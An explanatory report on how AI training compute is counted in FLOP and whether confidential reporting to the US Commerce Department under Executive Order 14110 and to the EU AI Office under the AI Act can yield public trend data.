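# Confidential reporting of AI training compute to governments, and whether it restores public trend data

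## Training compute figures and what a public trend needs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 3 followed by 23 zeros. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains the main public dataset of stated or estimated training compute for AI models.

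For years anyone could follow this growth because developers published the numbers in their research papers. The developers of the largest models have mostly stopped doing so. Meanwhile, governments in the United States and the European Union have written training compute into law, and some of their rules require developers to give officials information that the public does not see. Whether any of this information becomes public in a form that shows a trend depends on what exactly the developer counts, who else has to count it, and whether an outsider can check the result.

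### How to count the operations

A language model consists mainly of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed the model text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Each token requires two passes through the model. In the forward pass the model produces its prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Together that is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D training tokens:

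training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the count this way in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use it. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) splits the 6 into the same 2 and 4. The formula omits some computation, notably part of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another.

OpenAI published the figures needed to calculate GPT-3's training compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, lists 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the total in the paper's table. This calculation omits attention operations, which, according to the paper, typically make up less than 10% of the compute for models of this kind. The table also gives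 the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The units are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPS" for both an amount of computation and a speed.

The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the model. For these, N has to be the number of active parameters.

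### Why people track it

Forecasting is the oldest reason to track training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. Their fitted exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the compute, if well allocated, lowers the loss by about 11%. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, so forecasters could extrapolate it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

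Legislators adopted training compute as a measure because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies; the EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Legislators can use trend data to estimate how many models a fixed threshold will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from 10 in the low scenario to 80 in the high one.

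Compute figures also let outsiders check companies' claims. If a developer announces that its model matches a rival's at a fraction of the cost, readers need the compute totals for both models to judge the claim. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training data, had to calculate such totals for the open models it used as a comparison, which was possible only because their developers still publish parameter and token counts. Official bodies also use outside expertise in this field. Epoch AI (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, among the clients that paid for its advice in 2025.

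### From published inputs to withheld ones

Until about 2022, leading developers routinely published what the formula needs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could fill a table with parameters, tokens and FLOP for the main language models of the day. The largest version of each of four models looked like this:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
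|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |

Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, yet the two took almost the same compute to train, because Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text. Parameter counts alone would have suggested that DeepMind had sharply cut its training compute. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, then took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about eight times as much as GPT-3. Some companies disclosed more than the basic inputs. For *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), OpenAI supplied its own measurements of GPT-3's total operations and of the chips' speed and power draw.

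OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the kinds of data used and explains that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from scores. The section gives no parameter count, token count or compute total. OpenAI gave two partial figures elsewhere. At the launch, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, at its Stargate site in Texas. Converting that to FLOP also requires the chip model, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked a box for "More than 10 trillion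 tokens" of text. That is at least 33 times GPT-3's total, but the box has no upper limit, and the formula cannot be applied without a parameter count.

OpenAI is typical in this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training data sources, filtering and the company's web crawler, but gives no figures for parameters, tokens or compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks training compute among the topics on which the companies it scores are most opaque, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the same of the whole industry. But companies can choose to disclose more. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the same index, which attributes the spread in scores mostly to the priority each company gives to transparency.

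### Reporting, publishing and keeping records

A law that "requires disclosure" of training compute may impose any of three duties, and they have very different consequences for public data.

When a developer must report its training compute to a government body, the law may bar officials from releasing the figure. A confidential report adds to public knowledge only if the body later publishes the figure or an aggregate statistic (a total, count or average) that covers several companies.

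A duty to publish requires a developer to put information where anyone can read it. OpenAI's summary of training content exists because the AI Act imposes this duty. Such a duty may guarantee little, since the official form requires only a range, and the top range has no upper limit.

A record-keeping duty requires a developer to record the information and keep it in case a government asks. Until the government asks, it does not have the figure. Outsiders can see the figure only after two decisions, one to request the record and another to release it.

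A single law can impose different duties for different facts about the same model. The AI Act's duty to publish information about training content, for example, does not determine who may see a compute total.

### Five tests for a disclosed figure

A trend line is a set of dated points, each with a size. Five questions decide whether a disclosure can add a usable point.

A compute figure can be placed on a trend chart only if it comes with a model and a date. The date can be ambiguous because a company may release a model months after the training run. What counts as a model can also be ambiguous. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, and Epoch AI counts the pair as one model. Under a law that counted every released variant, they would be two models, and the list would grow faster with no change in the underlying training runs.

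Measuring how fast the largest training runs are growing requires compute figures, because statements that models lie above a threshold support only a count of large models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model trained at the scale of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 30 others had passed that threshold by June 2025. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used fifty times as much compute as the threshold. At fivefold growth a year, that difference amounts to nearly two and a half years of growth, which readers cannot see if models are reported only as "above 10^25".

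Does the figure follow a stable definition? This is where a series can go wrong without anyone noticing. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) sets out. *Optimizer Memory Schedules* takes a third course and counts the output layer but not the input table. Those differences matter mainly for small models. Others are larger:

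- Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute counts that step as two FLOP; a developer that counted it as one would halve its total.
- Trinity Large, an open mixture-of-experts model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any token. With 17 trillion training tokens, *ÜberWeb* puts its compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who wrongly used all 400 billion would get about 4 × 10^25, on the other side of the AI Act's threshold.
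- Reinforcement learning needs its own arithmetic. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token for ordinary training but 8 for each token the model generates while practising, or 10 if a second, reference model also processes the text.

A compute total may include or exclude training done after a model's initial training run. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in a separate column. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, a data series that switched from one practice to the other would show a jump or a dip caused by the change in counting.

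A public trend needs compute figures from all large developers. In 2023 Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models but had compute values for only 44. Gaps matter most among the largest models, where a handful of companies set the trend. Trinity Large, whose inputs are public, used roughly one four-hundredth of the compute of Grok 4, so a chart based on models like it would fall far below the frontier. If companies also publish figures in some years and not others, the trend line will partly reflect their willingness to publish.

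A public trend needs compute figures whose error is known. Where developers withhold a total, public datasets use estimates based on hardware, model design or test scores, and Epoch AI labels each record by its uncertainty. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. If compute grows fivefold a year, those margins equal about eight months, seventeen months and a little over two years of growth. A decade-long trend would still be visible despite errors of this size, provided they are not all in the same direction, but a slowdown that began last year probably would not. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

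A training compute total reported by the developer should be far more precise than an outside estimate, since the developer has the logs. But outsiders who see only the final number may not know how large its error is, and they have no obvious way to tell whether the developer counted carefully, carelessly, or in a way that suited it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these tests. Legal texts set out what a developer must hand over and what officials may release, while system cards, company summaries and official lists show what has been published in practice. Audits such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index cover many companies with the same set of questions. Outside estimates are the baseline that official figures would have to improve on. Technical research on verifying a developer's count addresses the problem of trust. There is a longer record in other industries, where statistical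 agencies have turned confidential company reports into published totals for decades.

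## The US federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, creating a federal reporting duty tied to training compute. President Trump revoked the order just under fifteen months later. The Commerce Department ran one survey under the order and proposed a permanent reporting system, but never put that system into force.

### What the order required

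Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on owners of large computing clusters and on companies building, or showing an intent to build, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control.

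Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training activities, how they protected them, and who owned and held the model weights, which are the trained parameters. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The order used a model's training compute only to decide whether its developer had to report, and did not require the developer to report the amount.

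Commerce was to set the technical thresholds itself, and the order supplied interim ones. The department changed some of them in the rule it proposed a year later:

| | Order 14110, interim | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey, also at 10^23 |
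| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

A cluster at the reporting threshold could complete a reportable training run in roughly a month. At its peak of 10^20 operations per second, it would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation it would need about 29 days. Cluster reports would therefore have given officials information about the capacity to train large models before those models existed. They would have been a poor substitute for compute totals, though, because officials could not have determined from a cluster's speed how long it spent training any one model or whether it was serving users instead.

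The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model. At a minimum, the report had to identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Here too, the order did not require the size of the run.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act to impose its duties on developers and cluster owners. This Korean War statute lets the president take a broad range of actions in the name of national defence, including collecting information from industry under section 705. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) explains that governments had used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. Those surveys typically led to long written assessments,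 including one of the AI industry in 1994. The order's reporting duty was new in that it had no end date.

### The September 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at Commerce, proposed its permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Each quarter, a company would first email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or if it planned to do either within six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October.

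BIS would then send the company questions, to be answered within 30 days. The company would have seven days to respond to any request for clarification and 14 days to correct an incomplete filing. A company that had reported once but had nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven consecutive quarters.

This procedure did not require companies to state a compute total. The notification had to identify the activity, and any training run above 10^26 operations qualified. BIS's questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order: training activities and their security, the weights, red-team results, and other information on safety or national security. The proposal let BIS go beyond those subjects, so it could have asked for a total, but it did not have to. The list also left out the computing power of clusters, although BIS's introduction to the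 rule repeated the order's requirement on that point. BIS could count on learning only that a model's training run exceeded the threshold. Because companies had to give notice in advance, some of the information BIS received would have described plans that later changed.

BIS defined its terms more carefully. It specified that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, which is also how Epoch AI counts it. Cluster speeds had to exclude sparsity, a technique of skipping zeros that lets chipmakers advertise higher peak speeds. "Training" included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as the initial run. But BIS did not explain whether developers should add together the operations from these stages, which would matter for a further-trained model such as DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek would probably have had no duty to report, since the rule applied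 to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to people located in the United States.

BIS promised to treat every answer as confidential under section 705. As BIS describes it, the section prohibits publishing or disclosing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national defense". That condition is hard to meet for trend data, because helping researchers forecast progress or legislators set a threshold is not enough on its own. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it safely. The proposal contains no plan to publish a summary, and BIS did not discuss whether it could release aggregate statistics, as agencies do for other industries.

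### What the commenters wanted

Critics of the legal basis thought the government was stretching an emergency statute. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule as an abuse of the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, had argued in an earlier brief that previous presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked the authority for parts of the order itself.

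Bullock disagreed, pointing out that section 705 is broadly worded and that the Act defines national defence to include critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for purposes with little connection to weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock seems to have the better argument on the statute's wording, but accepted that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy. The dispute appears never to have reached a court. Any lawsuit would probably have had to come from one of the large AI companies, and none of those that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

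Business groups focused on how often companies would have to report. BIS estimated that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports instead. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024) also raised concerns about the quarterly schedule. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for twice-yearly reporting and more time to answer questions.

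Companies also worried about what would happen to their answers. Anthropic wanted BIS to handle them securely, while the Americans for Prosperity Foundation warned of a threat to proprietary information. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to restrict how it used the answers. Standardised questions would have suited a statistical series because BIS could have compared answers across companies and quarters, but restrictions on use could have hindered publication.

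Several AI policy groups wanted BIS to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed wider quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended a voluntary way for individual staff and third parties to report. The proposed rule did not provide BIS with another source to compare with a company's own account, which a registry or a staff channel could have supplied.

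An agency normally responds to comments when it issues a final rule. BIS never issued one, and there appears to be no official reply to any of these points.

### What BIS collected and what became public

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register notice describes the companies' answers as responsive to section 4.2(a) of the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the exercise a "pilot survey" and gives no results. Neither document discloses how many companies received the survey or whether BIS asked them for compute totals.

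The closest thing to an official statistic comes from the proposed rule's section on small businesses. To show that the rule would not burden them, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The estimate is too vague to be a data point because it combines developers with cluster owners, and its lower end would mean that no company had to report.

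In the same passage, BIS wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use, citing an article Epoch AI published in April 2024. BIS had already been collecting answers from the developers themselves when it wrote this, yet it used an outside dataset to support a public claim about the size of their models. Its duty of confidentiality may explain the choice, since it could hardly have cited the companies' answers, but whatever the reason, the survey added nothing visible to what the public already knew.

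President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than a year after BIS sent the survey. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of his predecessor's actions. The revocation ended BIS's instruction to collect the information but did not change the Defense Production Act, the statute BIS had relied on. The proposed rule stalled, and as of February 2026 FR Tracker's list of the rule's documents, *Docket No. 240905-0231*, showed only the original proposal, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal.

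Another federal use of a compute threshold ended soon afterwards. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that Biden's AI order had also used training compute as a proxy for capability. BIS announced on 12 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule (*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025), three days before companies were due to start complying.

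Freedom-of-information law does not seem to have made the reported data public. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Complaint* (2024), filed on 10 January 2024, sought records on how Commerce and its standards agency were implementing the order. The foundation had made its requests in November 2023, before BIS sent the survey, so they could not have been seeking the companies' answers. No compute figure, company count or summary of the survey appears to have become public through that lawsuit or otherwise. A request for the answers themselves would probably have failed. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information and records protected by another statute, and section 705 gives a strong basis for claiming the latter exemption.

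### The federal position in late 2026

No general federal duty to report training compute appears to be in force in late 2026. The main federal instrument on frontier models is now Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets no compute threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" through a classified process that tests their abilities in cyberattack and defence. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars using these provisions to require a licence or permit.

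Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the text and the names of the participants, and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) cites a White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but declined to describe its contents. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

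Officials withheld all 30 records, amounting to 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which examines the government's letter of 30 October and the accompanying index. One record was the seven-page framework, for which officials claimed the national security exemption, among others. Another 28 were messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld these partly under the exemption for confidential commercial information, because it had derived the partners' names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

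None of these records is known to contain a compute figure, and perhaps none does, given how the 2026 order defines its models. The case is still relevant because it shows how officials currently respond to requests for information about their dealings with AI developers. They withheld even the programme's rules, which are presumably less sensitive to a company than the size of its training runs.

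Congress had not replaced the lost duty by autumn 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that one House bill would impose transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements on developers of advanced AI, but that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. State legislatures have reused the 10^26 threshold in their own laws. A presidential order of December 2025 (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) called for a review to identify, among others, state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose or report information.

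### What so short a record can show

This episode does not show whether confidential compute reports can become public statistics. BIS ran only one survey, which could not have shown a trend even if published in full. Earlier surveys under section 705 typically ended in written assessments, so BIS might have produced one on AI if the order had lasted longer.

The terms of the proposed rule are better evidence, because they do not depend on how long the system survived. If the rule had taken effect, BIS would probably have received many notifications by now, judging by Epoch AI's projection for models above 10^26 FLOP. BIS could have counted the notifications each quarter and, if it found a lawful way to release the count, shown how quickly the number of large training runs was rising. It could not have shown how quickly the compute used per run was growing unless it also asked developers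 for their compute totals.

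## What developers must tell the EU AI Office about compute

Unlike the American order, the AI Act requires a compute total. A developer planning a large enough training run must send an estimate to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It must also keep a fuller record that the Commission's AI Office can request. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes, and the two articles that matter most here, 52 and 53, appear to be unchanged. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin, the amendments postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not affect the start of enforcement against model developers on 2 August 2026.

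### The estimate and the notification

The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the "provider" (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name) must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold.

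The article does not specify how to state the number, but the European Commission supplied that detail in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Because companies set aside chips well before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. Otherwise, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds that threshold.

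The notification should give the amount of compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider estimated it. Such a notification is much more useful for tracking trends than the one the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, which would have shown only that a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer notifies the Commission of that figure before training begins. A year later it adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 3.6 × 10^25. The guidelines do not appear to require a second notification when a notified model's total grows. A series built only from notifications would therefore record planned compute, even for runs that companies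 later cut short or extended, and its dates would fall months before the models' release.

A notification may contain more information if the provider argues that its model, despite its size, does not pose systemic risk. The Commission strongly advises such providers to submit any other information that bears on the model's abilities, including parameter and training-example counts. Providers that accept the classification don't have this reason to volunteer it.

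### The documentation and its form

Article 53 imposes a duty that also covers smaller models. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose AI if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and supply it on request to the AI Office and national authorities. Annex XI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the minimum contents, which include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

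This is a record-keeping duty, and open-source models are exempt from it unless they pose systemic risk.

Most of the detail on precision comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that independent experts drafted and that companies can sign to show compliance. Its transparency chapter, which Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, introduce as chair and vice-chair of the responsible working group, includes a standard form. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", meaning companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. These are the fields that bear on compute:

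| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days, and days of chip use by type of chip, at least one significant figure | A range, from under 1 month to over 6 months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, at least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
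| Compute for a benchmark task after training | FLOP, at least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | A range; the top one is over 1 trillion | Same range |
| Size of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |

Both kinds of authority also receive a description of how the provider measured compute and energy. If a provider cannot estimate its energy use because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information, it may enter "N/A" and explain what is missing. The AI Office will then estimate the energy use itself from the information on computing resources, according to the European Commission's list of frequently asked questions.

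National authorities get a much less precise figure for a run's compute than the AI Office does. The 300-billion-parameter model in the example would appear to them as 10^25 FLOP, and so would a model trained with three times as much compute. Each entry covers a tenfold range, equal to about seventeen months of growth at the recent rate, so a national authority could not use these entries to measure year-to-year growth in training compute.

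Downstream providers receive no compute figure, so totals cannot reach the public through them. Even a paying customer that needs the figure to determine its legal obligations may not get it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

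The AI Office can request a model's parameter count, data size and days of chip use as well as its compute total, and can check roughly whether they agree. But the parameter field is for total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion, so multiplying its total parameters by the token count would overstate its compute about thirtyfold.

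### The EU's counting rules

An annex to the guidelines gives two ways to estimate training compute. One, the architecture-based method, multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, this simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens has an estimated training compute of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

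The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation. In another of the Commission's examples, a run took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the run used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Both methods count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

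A provider may use any method that, in its own best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The developer in the example reported 2.7 × 10^25, so it would comply if the true total were anywhere from 1.9 to 3.5 × 10^25. At fivefold growth a year, that error equals two or three months of progress, compared with about eight months for the estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident". Comparisons between two models are less reliable. If both figures were wrong by the maximum in opposite directions, the true increase behind a reported fivefold increase could be as small as 2.7-fold or as large as 9.3-fold. Errors in different directions would partly cancel over several years and developers, so a trend should still be visible.

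A harder matter is which computation belongs in the total. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples on both sides:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access, including discarded samples | Yes |
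| Training models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not |
| Tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming | Need not |
| Experiments that help only through what staff learn from them | Need not |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs help train this one | Need not |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | Need not |
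| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not |

Developers must count the computation used to generate synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. This suits current practice because reinforcement learning also has a model generate many attempts, and counting only the final updates would leave out a growing part of the computation.

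The phrase "need not" lets providers choose whether to count calculations they repeat to save memory. Some developers discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, or a third more. A developer that takes its figure from chip logs might include this extra compute, while one that uses the 6 × N × D formula would leave it out. The AI Office could adjust for the difference because each figure comes with a description of the method, but a reader who saw only the totals could not.

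The definition of training compute also changes at the threshold. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Developers use the broader cumulative count for models with systemic risk, and to determine whether a model is one. A developer that relies heavily on private synthetic data could therefore have two correct totals for the same model, and a chart that mixed documentation from both classes would show an artificial jump near 10^25 FLOP.

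None of these counting rules is binding. The guidelines set out how the Commission interprets and will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to adopt binding methods for measuring compute and energy so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had moved the energy method down its list of priorities for the year. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies a need for standardised methods of estimating compute and discusses the difficulty of verifying declared training runs.

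### One training run, one model

The Commission treats everything a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. Pre-training is the main run on a large body of data that gives a model its general abilities. Later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and upgrades are part of that model's "lifecycle", even if the provider does them after release or gives the result a new name. If DeepSeek reported V3 and R1 under this rule, it would report them as one model.

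The rule keeps marketing launches from inflating the number of models. It also means that a model has no single, final compute total. If a company keeps training the same base for two years, it has one model whose total keeps rising, and the company must update the documentation to match. To place the model on a chart, someone would have to choose a date and use the total as of that date. Old versions of the documentation would help with this, and the form includes a version number and the date of its last update.

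The European Commission acknowledges that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public. So someone comparing an official count with a list of product launches would not always know which launches to combine.

If a company other than the original developer modifies a model using more than a third as much compute as the original training used, the Commission generally regards that company as the provider of a new model. The company then only has to document the modification.

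### Confidentiality and requests for documents

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* reproduces the rule that governs what officials may do with the figures. The Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, so as to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, inspections and investigations, and public security, among other interests. Article 53 applies this rule expressly to technical documentation.

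Article 78 is looser than section 705 of the American Defense Production Act, which bars disclosure unless the president makes a finding about national defence. The European rule protects particular interests and does not mention statistics. The Commission could probably publish an average across many providers if it revealed nothing about any one of them, because such an average would be hard to call a trade secret. A developer would almost certainly claim its own total as confidential, since rivals could use it to infer spending and strategy. Trade-secrecy claims already make the AI Act harder to enforce, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

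Two other parts of Article 78 may matter more to a long-run data series. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their tasks under the Act, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Tracking the growth of training compute is not obviously such a purpose. If officials deleted each model's figures after completing their checks, they might have no data left to compile into a trend ten years later.

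A member of the public could request the figures from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. General appeals to transparency rarely establish such an interest. In some fields, such as merger control, EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume harm for entire files without assessing each document. The courts do not appear to have decided whether that presumption extends to AI Act files.

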